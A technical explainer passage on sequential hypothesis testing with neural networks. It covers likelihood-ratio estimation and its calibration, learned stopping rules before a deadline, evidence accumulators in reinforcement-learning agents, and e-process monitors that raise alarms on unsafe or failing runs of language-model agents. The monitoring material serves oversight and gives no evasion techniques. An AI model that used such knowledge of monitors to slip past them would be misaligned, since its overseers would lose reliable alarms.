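LSTM-m and LSTM-s are earlier methods based on a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past frames forward. Their training encourages the network's confidence in the correct class to rise steadily during a video. At a mean of five frames, SPRT-TANDEM with N = 10 makes less than a third as many errors as either of them. The difference disappears by 19 frames, so the advantage of SPRT-TANDEM is that it reaches accurate decisions sooner.

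With N = 0, the method treats frames as independent and still reaches 99.20%, so most of this benefit doesn't come from modeling dependence. Using the same estimated ratios but stopping after a fixed number of frames took more frames than the sequential test, so choosing when to stop explains part of the gain. On videos of people doing handstand push-ups or walking on their hands, accuracy at a mean of five frames rose from 94.66% with N = 0 to 95.10% with N = 10, but there were only 105 test videos.

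The researchers tried many thresholds and plotted the accuracy and mean number of frames for each. If a video ran out, they set the thresholds to zero to force a decision. They never set thresholds for a target error rate, such as 1%, and checked whether they achieved it, so the experiment doesn't test Wald's error bounds. The plot can't reveal whether every estimate is twice as large as it should be, because doubling all the estimates and thresholds leaves every decision, and therefore the curve, unchanged. The results show that the estimates rank sequences well, but a designer who takes a threshold from Wald's formula also needs the estimates to be the right size.

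### More than two classes

With several classes, the network has to estimate a ratio for each pair. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* introduces MSPRT-TANDEM, which combines these estimates with the pairwise stopping rule. The network outputs posteriors and computes every ratio from them, so the ratios are always consistent. If a crate is three times as likely as a person, and a person is three times as likely as a clear aisle, then a crate is nine times as likely as a clear aisle.

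The method also replaces the loss. If k is the true class and λ_kl is the estimated log-likelihood ratio of k over l, the log-sum-exp loss is

log(1 + sum over all rivals l of exp(−λ_kl)),

averaged over frames and examples, with every class given equal weight. It equals minus the logarithm of the posterior of the true class when the priors are equal, so it is a form of cross-entropy. In the earlier example with weights of 27 for a crate, 3 for a person and 1 for a clear aisle, the loss when there is a crate is log(31/27), or 0.14.

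Unlike the earlier loss, this one is consistent, meaning that the best-fitting network's estimates approach the true ratios as the number of training sequences grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true ratios and that any sequence possible in one class is possible in the others. It does not bound the error after a given number of training sequences.

The log-sum-exp loss also concentrates training on the wrong class that the network weights most heavily. Suppose the true class is "crate", but the network gives "person" nine times the weight of "crate" and gives "clear" the same weight as "crate". Under the log-sum-exp loss, the correction for "person" is nine times as strong as the one for "clear". With a separate logistic loss for each pair, it would be only 1.8 times as strong. In the paper's experiments, the log-sum-exp loss performed consistently but only slightly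 better than the separate logistic losses.

When some classes are rare, a designer can give them extra weight during training. The paper proves that the resulting loss is still lower for a network that separates the classes than for one that guesses. But the estimated ratios may no longer converge to the true ones, so Wald's formula can't be used to set their thresholds.

### When estimates hit a ceiling

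Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, found that the estimated ratios can stop growing while the true ones continue to rise. They simulated sequences of 50 normally distributed observations from two classes, so they could calculate the true ratio. In the harder of two settings, where each observation adds 4 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, or 200 over the sequence, the estimates leveled off well short of the true ratio. The estimates did not level off in the other setting, where each observation adds only 1 on average.

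The cause was how common networks keep their internal numbers small. A recurrent network typically passes these numbers through the function tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. The estimate is a weighted sum of the results, so it has a maximum. Some transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, average over frames instead. If ten independent frames each carry one unit of evidence, the average is one, but the total should be ten.

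Increasing the training set from 80,000 sequences to a million left the error about the same. This doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, because a network with a ceiling can't represent the true ratios.

They repaired both kinds of network. In the recurrent one, they replaced tanh with

f(x) = sign(x) × (√(1 + |x|) − 1),

which grows without limit but more and more slowly. For example, f(3) is 1 and f(99) is 9. In the transformer, they added up the frames in the window and divided by a constant, so that the result can grow as frames arrive. Both changes reduced the estimation error when the true ratios were large. On three sets of real videos, the repaired networks also made fewer classification errors, mostly after many frames.

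The true likelihood ratios for real videos are unknown. The researchers assumed that these ratios keep growing because real scenes keep providing new information, but when a smeared lens hides that information, an estimate that levels off is correct.

A ceiling on the estimated log-likelihood ratio matters most when the permitted error rate is low. A threshold of 2.9 is enough for an error rate of 5%, but an error rate of one in a million requires 13.8. If the estimates never exceed 10, the robot will never reach the stricter threshold, however long it watches.

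### Learning when to stop before a deadline

Backward induction gives the best rule before a deadline, but it needs the average cost of continuing from each state, which isn't known for video. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons*, estimate it from training sequences with a method called FIRMBOUND:

1. Train a network to estimate the likelihood ratios, and use it to compute the posteriors at every frame of every training sequence.
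2. At the last frame, record the expected loss of answering for each sequence.
3. Go back one frame. Fit a curve that predicts the next frame's recorded cost from the current posterior, and add the cost of taking another frame. This gives the expected cost of continuing.
4. For each sequence, record the cost of stopping or the expected cost of continuing, whichever is lower. Repeat step 3 until the first frame.

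When the system is running, it stops as soon as the expected loss from answering is no greater than the curve predicts for continuing. The true curve is concave, as in Wald and Wolfowitz's proof, so one version of FIRMBOUND fits only concave curves. The researchers prove that this version approaches the best rule as the training data grow, provided the network is large enough. It took about ten hours to train on a simple simulated problem. A faster version based on Gaussian process regression, a standard way of fitting smooth curves, took about twenty minutes but lacks the same guarantee.

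Tests of FIRMBOUND used simulated data, videos with up to 101 classes, and FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings. Its clearest gain was on simulated evidence that swings back and forth before settling on the correct side, where it made far fewer errors than constant thresholds. On several other datasets, it was no more accurate than constant thresholds at the same average speed. But its stopping times varied less in every dataset. Their variance was 31% lower for videos of real and faked faces, 27% lower for engine noise, and only 2–3% lower for two large collections of human actions.

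FIRMBOUND's curves depend only on the frame number and the current posterior, so other signs that the lens is smeared don't change them. The researchers use the network's own posteriors to compute the loss from stopping, so an overconfident network will underestimate that loss. They therefore compare these losses only for models with well-calibrated posteriors, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

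A FIRMBOUND model is trained for one deadline and one cost per frame, so changing either means retraining. Yu's CC-AOS trains one network that takes the cost and the number of remaining observations as inputs. Training starts with one observation remaining and works backwards, using many randomly chosen costs at each step. The network's design guarantees that the predicted cost of continuing never falls as the cost per observation rises.

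Yu trained CC-AOS on FordA with deadlines of 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps, and tested it on deadlines of 25, 35 and 45 at two costs each. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Deadline (cost per step 0.002375) | CC-AOS | FIRMBOUND, concave version | Tuned constant threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 35 steps | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| 45 steps | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.091 |

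Across all six settings, the cost was 15.75% lower on average than with FIRMBOUND. Training took 18 seconds, compared with about 53 minutes for six FIRMBOUND models. But in the table, FIRMBOUND did worse as the deadline moved later. A later deadline can't make the best possible rule worse, because the robot can still stop early. FIRMBOUND's curves must therefore have fitted poorly here, perhaps because errors build up over the backward steps, so the 15.75% reduction partly reflects a weak baseline.

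The constant thresholds had an average cost of 0.129 over the six settings, compared with 0.131 for CC-AOS, but they were tuned separately for each setting. CC-AOS is therefore most useful when costs and deadlines change often. The evidence comes from a single training run on one real dataset, and the cost was again calculated from the network's own posteriors rather than from its actual mistakes.

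Two other papers adapt these ideas to different goals. *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) lets the designer set a required sensitivity (the share of true cases the system must detect) and a limit on cost, whereas FIRMBOUND requires a penalty for each error. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) applies FIRMBOUND to dialogs and to runs of language-model agents, where stopping means raising an alarm and reaching the end without an alarm means predicting no failure. It uses as evidence the log-odds of failure, calculated from a model's probability of failure after each turn. These log-odds are a true log-likelihood ratio only if the probability accounts for every earlier turn and the prior has been divided out.

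A network can learn when to stop without estimating likelihood ratios. In *A Policy for Early Sequence Classification*, Cao, Utke and Klabjan (2023) train a network to classify a sequence at every step. For each training sequence, they find the step at which stopping would have best balanced accuracy and speed, and train a second output to wait until that step. On movie reviews read one word at a time, their network stopped soon after the words "a really awful movie". The area under its speed-accuracy curve was 17.7% larger than that of a standard reinforcement-learning method. But the network has no running total to compare with Wald's thresholds, and the designer sets the balance between speed and accuracy during training. With SPRT-TANDEM, the designer can change that balance afterwards by moving the thresholds.

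### What an inflated ratio does to the error rate

Suppose the robot has a fast camera and each frame carries very little evidence, so overshoot is negligible. The designer wants both error rates to be 5%, so sets the thresholds at log 19 and −log 19, or 2.94 and −2.94. But the network's estimates of the log-likelihood ratio are always twice the true value, perhaps because it counts every frame twice.

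When the estimate reaches 2.94, the true log-likelihood ratio is only 1.47. The readings are 4.4 times as probable under the chosen hypothesis, not the 19 times the designer wanted. The actual error rate is 1/(1 + 4.4), or 18.7%. With a stricter target, the actual error rate exceeds the target by a larger factor.

| Estimate divided by true value | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
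| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 12.3% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 17.8% | 9.1% |

An estimate that is too small delays the decision instead. If the network outputs half the true value, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.3%, but the robot takes 2.2 times as many frames on average.

A designer who knows how wrong the estimate can be can adjust Wald's bound. Suppose the estimated log-likelihood ratio is never more than ε above the true one. When the estimate reaches log B, the true ratio is at least B × e^−ε, so the bound on false alarms grows by a factor of e^ε. If the estimate is even 0.05 too high on every frame, the error adds up to 1 over twenty frames and makes the bound 2.7 times as large. Designers rarely know such a limit for a neural network, so they have to measure its errors.

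### What calibration can repair

To calibrate the estimates, the designer runs the network on held-out sequences and compares its estimates with the correct answers. In the example, the designer would find that only 81% of verdicts with an estimated posterior of 95% are right. Dividing every log-likelihood ratio by two would fully correct the estimates. The designer could instead leave the estimates alone and raise the thresholds until the error rate on held-out sequences is 5%.

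The designer has to check how accurate the verdicts are when the robot stops collecting images and decides. In an obstructed aisle, the robot that drove off at the first score above 0.95 had a 64% chance of hitting an obstacle within fifty images, and perfect calibration on single images wouldn't change that. If half of all aisles are obstructed, about 39% of its decisions to drive are wrong, even though scores that high are right at least 95% of the time on randomly chosen images.

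Verifying a low error rate requires many held-out sequences. To be 95% confident that the robot misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 obstructed runs with no misses. These must be separate runs, because a thousand frames of the same crate provide little information about how the robot handles other crates.

Calibration can't restore information that the network has lost. If the estimates level off at 5, sequences with true values of 5, 8 and 12 all get the same estimate. Held-out data can show how often the network is right about these sequences as a group, but not which ones deserve more confidence.

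A single correction can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose half of all aisles are dim, and the estimates are accurate in bright aisles but three times too large in dim ones. Raising the threshold to 6.6 gives the intended overall error rate of 5% on held-out sequences, but the robot is wrong in about 0.1% of bright aisles and 9.9% of dim ones. It also takes about two and a half times as long in bright aisles as a 5% error rate would require. The designer could calibrate bright and dim aisles separately, but only after noticing that lighting affects the estimates.

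The correction also holds only for conditions like those in the held-out data. If the network adds up scores for single frames, and the designer doubles the camera's frame rate without gaining new information, the estimates double and the old correction is too small. If obstacles become more or less common, the designer can keep the likelihood ratios and adjust only the prior, provided that clear and obstructed aisles still look the same. In a warehouse with different shelves or lighting, the designer has to collect new sequences and check the error rate again.

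## Evidence accumulators in reinforcement-learning agents

The networks in the previous section learned from sequences that people had labelled. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to earn more reward. Most of these agents must choose an action at every time step, even when their observations contain almost no useful information. To let an agent wait, designers usually add a no-op, an action that does nothing.

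Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, object that a policy with a no-op has to choose inaction again at every step. They propose making inaction the default, so that the agent does nothing until it has strong evidence for a particular action.

### One running total per action

Their accumulator module replaces the output layer of the policy. At each time step, it works as follows.

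1. Turn the observation into one number for each action, which is the evidence for that action.
2. Add each number to that action's running total.
3. Apply a softmax to the totals. This gives each action a preference between 0 and 1, and the preferences sum to 1.
4. If one preference is above the threshold, take that action. Otherwise do nothing and return to step 1.

If the totals are log-likelihoods and the priors are equal, the preferences are posterior probabilities and this is the posterior rule for several hypotheses. With ten actions, each has a preference of 0.1 before any evidence arrives, so the agent waits. It also waits when the evidence supports two actions about equally.

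A recurrent network with a no-op action could in principle learn the same behavior, so the case for the accumulator module is that it makes waiting easier to learn. Suppose an untrained network picks at random among ten guesses and a no-op, and any guess ends the episode. It will wait nine times in a row in only about one of every 2.4 billion episodes, so it will almost never learn how much a tenth observation helps. An accumulator agent reaches the tenth observation whenever it is still undecided after the first nine.

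### The brain circuit behind the design

The module is based on a theory about the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Their output neurons are active at rest and inhibit the regions that produce movement. An action starts when the inhibition on its own channel drops. Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, showed that this circuit has the connections needed to run the MSPRT. The calculation is

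log posterior of action i = y_i − log[exp(y_1) + exp(y_2) + … + exp(y_N)].

Here y_i is the evidence gathered for action i, multiplied by a constant that depends on how informative the signals are. In Bogacz and Gurney's model, the cortex adds up the evidence and a direct pathway through the basal ganglia carries each y_i. Other nuclei compute the last term, which is the same for every action and grows when several actions have strong support.

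Suppose an agent acts when the posterior for any action reaches 0.9. If the totals y for three actions are 3, 0 and 0, the leading action has a posterior of 0.91 and the agent acts. If they are 3, 2.5 and 0, the leading posterior is only 0.60 and the agent waits. A simpler race model, in which the agent acts as soon as any total reaches a fixed level, would treat the two cases alike. Bogacz and Gurney found that the race model takes much longer on average than the posterior rule to reach the same accuracy.

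Their theory covers animals that have already learned which response goes with which stimulus, and it assumes normally distributed signals. It also doesn't determine how to build an agent, because researchers interpret the same pathways differently. Agarwal and colleagues follow an account in which competition between the direct pathway and an indirect one determines how fast evidence builds up. *Decision threshold learning in the Basal Ganglia for multiple alternatives* (Griffith, Baker and Lepora, 2025) instead models the direct pathway as lowering the threshold and the indirect one as raising it.

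### A guessing game with ten digits

Agarwal and colleagues tested the module on a guessing game. The computer picks a secret digit from 0 to 9. At each step it shows the agent a digit, which is the secret one with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of the other nine at random. The agent can guess or wait for another digit. It earns 30 points for a correct guess, minus one point for every digit shown after the first. It loses 30 points if it guesses wrong or doesn't guess within 30 steps.

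Even at ε = 0.8, a patient agent can often pick out the secret digit, because it appears 20% of the time and each of the others appears only 9% of the time.

The researchers first simulated an accumulator that counts how often each digit has appeared and feeds the counts into the softmax. They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 episodes for each, and kept the best threshold for each noise level. They then trained three agents for 50,000 episodes with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one output chooses actions and another predicts future reward.

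The baseline was a small recurrent network whose actions were ten guesses and a no-op. The second agent used the same counts as the simulation and learned only the threshold. The third learned both the threshold and how to turn each observation into evidence. The last row of the table, added for comparison, is an agent that always guesses the first digit it sees. It is right with probability 1 − ε, so it earns 30(1 − 2ε) on average.

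| Average reward | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best simulated threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Recurrent network with no-op | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Learned threshold and evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Guess the first digit | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |

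### Why did the recurrent network fail?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network can't learn to wait until it is confident. But at ε = 0.2 it earned 26.9 points, while an agent that always guesses immediately can average at most 18, so the network must have learned to use the no-op at that setting. It also scored slightly higher than the agent that learned both the threshold and the evidence.

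At ε = 0.6 and 0.8, the recurrent network does worse than guessing the first digit, which requires neither memory nor waiting. This suggests that its training failed in some more basic way. At ε = 0.8, its average reward was −30 at both the start and the end of training. An agent that guesses at random is right one time in ten and averages −24, so the network is almost certainly not guessing at all at this noise level and seems to wait too long.

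The discount factor of 0.95 may have encouraged this. With it, a reward k steps away counts for only 0.95^k of its value. Discounting normally makes an agent hurry because it shrinks later gains, but it also shrinks later losses. A loss of 30 points thirty steps away counts as only 6.4, whereas guessing the first digit at ε = 0.8 loses an average of 18 points immediately. With discounting, then, saying nothing is better than guessing early. The accumulator agents had the same discount factor, which may be one reason they also struggled at ε = 0.8. There the learned threshold earned 5.5 points less than the best simulated one, and the agent that also learned its evidence did slightly worse than random guessing.

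Training also included a bonus for trying a variety of actions. Its weight was 5.0 for the recurrent network, 0.5 for the agent that learned only a threshold, and 1.0 and 2.0 for the two networks in the third agent. Ten of the recurrent network's eleven actions are guesses, so a strong bonus makes long waits rare during training. If all ten guesses have the same estimated return and the network balances reward against the bonus exactly, then with a weight of 5.0 it will wait 90% of the time only if the estimated return from waiting is 22.5 points higher than from guessing. With a weight of 0.5, a difference of 2.25 points is enough. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how the recurrent network performs with a smaller bonus.

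The comparison with the learned threshold is also uneven, because the agent that learned its threshold received ready-made evidence. Each digit arrived as a list of ten numbers with a 1 in that digit's position, and the module added up the lists. All digits play the same role in this game, so the agent only had to find one good threshold among nine candidates. The recurrent network received each digit as a four-bit binary code, such as 0110 for 6, and had to learn what the codes meant, how to count them and when to stop.

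The third agent received the same binary codes as the recurrent network, so it makes a fairer comparison. It earned 22.2 points at ε = 0.4, where the recurrent network earned 7.5, and 12.5 points at ε = 0.6, where the recurrent network earned −23. These large differences are the strongest evidence for the module, but some of the gap may come from the recurrent network's training settings.

### When a preference is not a probability

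In the simulation and in the agent that learned only a threshold, each digit shown adds 1 to its own total. The MSPRT would add the log-likelihood ratio instead, which is

log[(1 − ε) / (ε/9)] = log[9(1 − ε)/ε].

This is 3.58 at ε = 0.2, 2.60 at 0.4, 1.79 at 0.6 and 0.81 at 0.8. Like the constant in Bogacz and Gurney's formula, it scales the evidence according to how informative the signals are. Without it, the preferences look like probabilities but aren't. The table compares them with the true posteriors when an agent has seen only one digit, several times in a row.

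| Times the same digit has appeared | Preference | Posterior, ε = 0.2 | Posterior, ε = 0.6 | Posterior, ε = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.69 | Above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.86 | Above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.94 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |

A designer might set the threshold at 0.9, expecting at most one guess in ten to be wrong. At ε = 0.2 the agent would keep waiting long after it had enough evidence, and at ε = 0.8 it would be wrong more often than the designer intended.

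The simulated accumulator still scores well because tuning its threshold for each noise level recovers most of the lost performance. As with the bright and dim aisles, no single threshold suits both easy and hard cases. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the accumulator guesses as soon as the first two digits match. That is sensible at ε = 0.2 but a poor choice at ε = 0.8, where such a guess is right only 36% of the time.

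The agent that learns its own evidence could learn the right scale, but it could also learn one that makes the threshold meaningless. With ten actions, a single observation that adds more than 4.4 to one action's total pushes that action's preference above 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues limit how much evidence one observation can add, but they choose the limit by hand. The training doesn't require the totals to be correct log-likelihoods, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

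### What the game leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues present the module as a way to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Their game doesn't test this directly, because the penalty is the same for staying silent as for being wrong. At ε = 0.8, an agent using the best simulated threshold averages −8.2 points. A correct guess earns between 1 and 30 points, so the agent must be right in 36% to 70% of episodes and wrong or silent in the rest. If silence carried no penalty, an agent that never guessed would score 0, which is higher than every agent in the ε = 0.8 column.

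The penalty for silence also makes a constant threshold a poor choice near the deadline. At step 30, a correct guess still earns one point and a wrong guess is penalized no more than silence, so the agent should always guess. An accumulator with a constant threshold may stay silent anyway. A threshold that falls as the deadline approaches, like the robot's, could therefore do better than the best constant threshold in the simulation.

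The secret digit also stays the same throughout an episode, and the totals return to zero when a new episode begins. A warehouse robot gets no signal to reset when a crate leaves the aisle. Suppose its sensor is right 70% of the time, and red readings, which indicate a crate, are 40 ahead of green ones when somebody removes the crate. If the running total never fades, the robot then needs 41 more green readings than red ones before its evidence favors a clear aisle. A robot that allowed for a 1% chance of change before each reading would never become nearly as certain that the crate was there, so its evidence would favor a clear aisle after five green readings in a row.

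Waiting can also change the situation. A car that does nothing at 50 kilometers an hour travels about 14 meters every second, so "no action" is not a safe default unless the designer first decides what the car does while it waits. For vehicles on open roads, Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding a signal, modeled on a third pathway in the basal ganglia, that suppresses all actions at once. Their published experiments cover only the guessing game, but they planned to test the module on tasks with changing states and then on Atari games.

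### Learning the threshold from reward

Other researchers have studied the threshold on its own, assuming that the agent already has good evidence. In *Threshold Learning for Optimal Decision Making*, Lepora (2016) penalizes the agent after each decision for every observation it made, and penalizes it further if the verdict was wrong. Averaged over many decisions, this penalty is the total cost that the designer minimized in an earlier section, so an agent that learns to maximize its reward will find the best threshold.

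Learning a threshold from rewards is difficult because single rewards vary far more than the average reward differs between thresholds. With a penalty of 100 for an error and 1 for a reading, the robot's average total penalty was 12.6 at a lead of four and 13.6 at a lead of five. The total for a single run at a lead of four is usually below 15 but sometimes over 100. The robot would need about 2,400 runs at each lead before the difference between the averages was twice its standard error, and it would make about 80 errors during the runs at a lead of four. If errors are collisions, the designer has to do this learning in simulation.

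Lepora compared two learning methods. The first, REINFORCE, is a standard rule that tries random variations and makes the successful ones more likely. Griffith and colleagues use a version that draws each threshold from a normal distribution and updates the mean of that distribution after every decision:

new mean = old mean + α × (reward − expected reward) × (threshold tried − old mean) / σ².

Here α is a small learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds tried. If a threshold above the old mean yields more reward than expected, the mean rises, and if it yields less, the mean falls. One lucky decision can push the mean the wrong way, but the errors tend to cancel over many decisions.

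Lepora's other method, Bayesian optimization, fits a curve to all the rewards so far and uses it to choose which threshold to try next. It found good thresholds after about 500 decisions, compared with about 5,000 for REINFORCE, but it took about a hundred times as much computation and its final thresholds varied more from one training run to another. Both methods came close to the best thresholds that Lepora found by exhaustive search.

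Griffith and colleagues extended this work to three options, using the basal-ganglia version of the MSPRT. The agent received three noisy signals at once and had to pick the one with the highest mean. The means were 10.3, 10 and 10, and each signal had a standard deviation of 1, so one observation gave very little evidence. REINFORCE again came close to the best threshold. When the penalty for an error changed from 80 times the penalty for an observation to 20 times, the agent learned a new threshold. If a cue announced each change, the agent could immediately return to a threshold it had learned earlier. A warehouse robot could use such a cue to switch between one threshold for empty night shifts and another for busy days.

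The learned thresholds were less accurate when errors were heavily penalized. High thresholds produce few errors and widely varying decision times, so small changes in the threshold have little effect on average reward and the learning rule gets a weak signal. For the same reason, the inaccuracy reduces average reward only slightly. But two thresholds that earn nearly the same reward can have quite different error rates, so a designer who cares about the error rate should check it separately.

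The agent also learns whatever trade-off between speed and accuracy the reward implies. In one experiment, Griffith and colleagues let it make as many decisions as it could in a fixed time, with no explicit penalty for each observation. The best option was worth 6 points and the others 2 in one condition, and 18 and 14 in another. Although the difference was 4 points in both conditions and the options were equally hard to tell apart, the agent learned to decide faster and less accurately when the rewards were higher. This was sensible because a wrong choice still earned 14 points and further deliberation left less time for other choices. People also tend to decide faster when the expected reward is higher.

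These agents learned when to stop but not how to weigh their observations. In the model of human choice by Miletić and colleagues, learning changes the evidence instead, because each accumulator draws on the learned values of the options. If an agent built this way kept adding the same stored estimate to its total, it would eventually reach any threshold without observing anything new, like the robot that counted copies of one reading as separate readings.

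### Learning to wait without a threshold

A built-in accumulator can make learning easier even when the agent doesn't choose when to stop. In *Evidence accumulation in deep RL agents powered by a cognitive model* (2022), Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj trained agents to move down a virtual track with towers on both sides and, at the end, turn toward the side with more towers. One agent had a memory that changed only when a new tower appeared, however much time passed between towers, and a built-in way to subtract one side's count from the other's. All the agents trained on tracks of 300 steps, and a perfect run earned 10 points.

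| Memory | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in counting and subtraction | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 724 |
| Gated recurrent network | 9.98 | 9.60 | 8.43 | 100,624 |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.48 | 4.60 | 4.70 | 34,024 |

The agent with built-in counting learned fastest and performed perfectly on tracks more than thirty times as long as those it had trained on. This is unsurprising, since its designers had built in the operations the task requires. The gated network, which can learn what to remember and what to discard, nearly matched it on the original track. The simple recurrent network failed to learn the task. Agarwal and colleagues also used a simple recurrent network as their baseline, so a gated one might have narrowed the gap in the guessing game.

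In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) show that a gated network can learn to accumulate evidence and stop without a built-in threshold. Their agents watched noisy dots on a screen and chose "left", "right" or "wait" at every step. They earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for waiting. All ten agents learned the task, and on average they were right 93.3% of the time and failed to answer in fewer than 1% of trials. A hand-built model that used only one step of motion was right 80.3% of the time.

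So an agent can learn to use a wait action, at least in this task. Several differences from the guessing game may have helped. The network had 128 gated memory units instead of 25 simple ones, and the researchers used a newer training algorithm. They also mixed easy and hard trials, so an agent could earn rewards on easy ones before it learned to wait.

Wispinski and colleagues controlled the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the discount factor. Agents that discounted future rewards less took longer and made fewer errors. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so discounting could only make delay less attractive. In the guessing game, where errors and silence had large penalties, discounting could make delay more attractive. A designer who uses a discount factor to discourage delay therefore has to check whether the delayed rewards are positive or negative. The dots task also doesn't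 show whether these agents would learn enough caution if errors were heavily penalized.

In about 73% of the networks' recurrent units, activity built up faster when the motion was stronger, as in the monkey neurons described earlier. The activity just before a response was most consistent with a threshold that fell over time. This threshold is the researchers' interpretation of the activity, and the network has no single number that a designer could raise to make the agent more careful. To change how careful the agent is, the designer would have to retrain the network or add a separate rule.

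In another version of the task, the agents answered by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets. They sometimes started toward one target and switched to the other on the way. These switches corrected errors more often than they caused them, although the statistical evidence for this was weak in the artificial agents (p = 0.048). An agent can start moving before it has finished deciding if the action takes time and can be reversed. Agarwal and colleagues' module can't change its choice this way, because crossing the threshold ends the episode.

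Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents without recurrent memory, which received only the four most recent frames. These agents learned faster than the agents with memory and exceeded the 80.3% benchmark. Like the agents with memory, they were slower and less accurate on hard trials. But their internal activity changed only at the last step before a response, which suggests that they were waiting for a single strong sample. The warehouse robot that drove off at the first image scoring above 0.95 used the same strategy.

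Speed and accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an agent accumulates evidence. A designer who can't interpret the network's internal activity could test this more directly by giving the agent a long sequence of weak observations that all favor the same answer. An agent that accumulates evidence should eventually act, while one that waits for a single strong observation should keep waiting.

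## Sequential tests that stop an unsafe action or a failing run

An agent that learns its threshold from reward makes many errors while learning, and its final threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate. A monitor has the narrower job of raising an alarm when something is wrong, and it can otherwise stay silent for as long as the agent works.

A one-sided test stops an action or run when the evidence against the null hypothesis that all is well reaches an upper threshold. It has no lower threshold for accepting that hypothesis, so the absence of an alarm means only that the evidence hasn't reached the upper threshold yet. Wald's bound on false alarms covers such a test when both hypotheses are fully specified. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 also covers null hypotheses that are not fully specified.

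### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose a robot packs glass jars, and the null hypothesis is that a certain grip breaks at most 8% of them. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against this hypothesis. Each broken jar multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25, and each intact jar multiplies it by 0.978. If the grip breaks exactly 8% of jars, the average factor is 0.08 × 1.25 + 0.92 × 0.978 ≈ 1. If it breaks fewer, the average factor is below one. So the gambler can't expect to gain unless the null hypothesis is false, and the money is a running measure of the evidence against it.

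The gambler can't increase their average money by choosing when to stop. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that this holds for every stopping rule because the gambler's money never falls below zero. A gambler with unlimited credit could bet one dollar on a fair coin, double the stake after every loss, and stop at the first win, and would be certain to finish one dollar ahead.

Ville's inequality follows in three steps.

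1. Let the gambler stop as soon as the money reaches 1/α. With α at 5%, that is 20 dollars.
2. If the null hypothesis is true, the average amount at the end is at most one dollar.
3. Let P be the chance of ever reaching 1/α. Runs that reach it contribute at least P × 1/α to the average, and the others can't contribute a negative amount. So P/α is at most 1, and P is at most α.

If M_t is the money after t jars, the result is

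P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

The robot can check the total after every jar, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 5%. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most one at every stopping time, under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. The likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses is one example. The 5% bound holds even if breakages are not independent, as long as the chance of breaking the next jar, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 8%.

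*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a designer who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below 1/α. The lower threshold suits an agent limited to, say, a hundred steps, but the error bound may fail if monitoring continues beyond the maximum.

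### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. A tester who fixes the sample size and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that this guarantee disappears if the data determine when the tester stops. With normally distributed measurements and a standard two-sided test, checking after each of ten measurements raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. A hundred checks raise it to 37%, and a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

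An e-process can provide a p-value without this fault. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that one divided by the e-process's highest value so far can be used like a p-value at any time. If the gambler's money peaked at 20 dollars, the p-value is 0.05, even if the gambler has since lost most of it.

Confidence scores also don't limit the error rates by themselves, even when they are accurate and checked only once. The robot's 95% cut-off on the posterior has the same weakness. In an example from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), applied here to 10,000 runs of an agent, a program accurately gives 9,900 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. The designer stops every run that scores below 1%, hoping to stop at most 1% of the successful ones. But about 50 of the successes are in the large group and 50 in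 the small one, so the rule stops about half of all successful runs.

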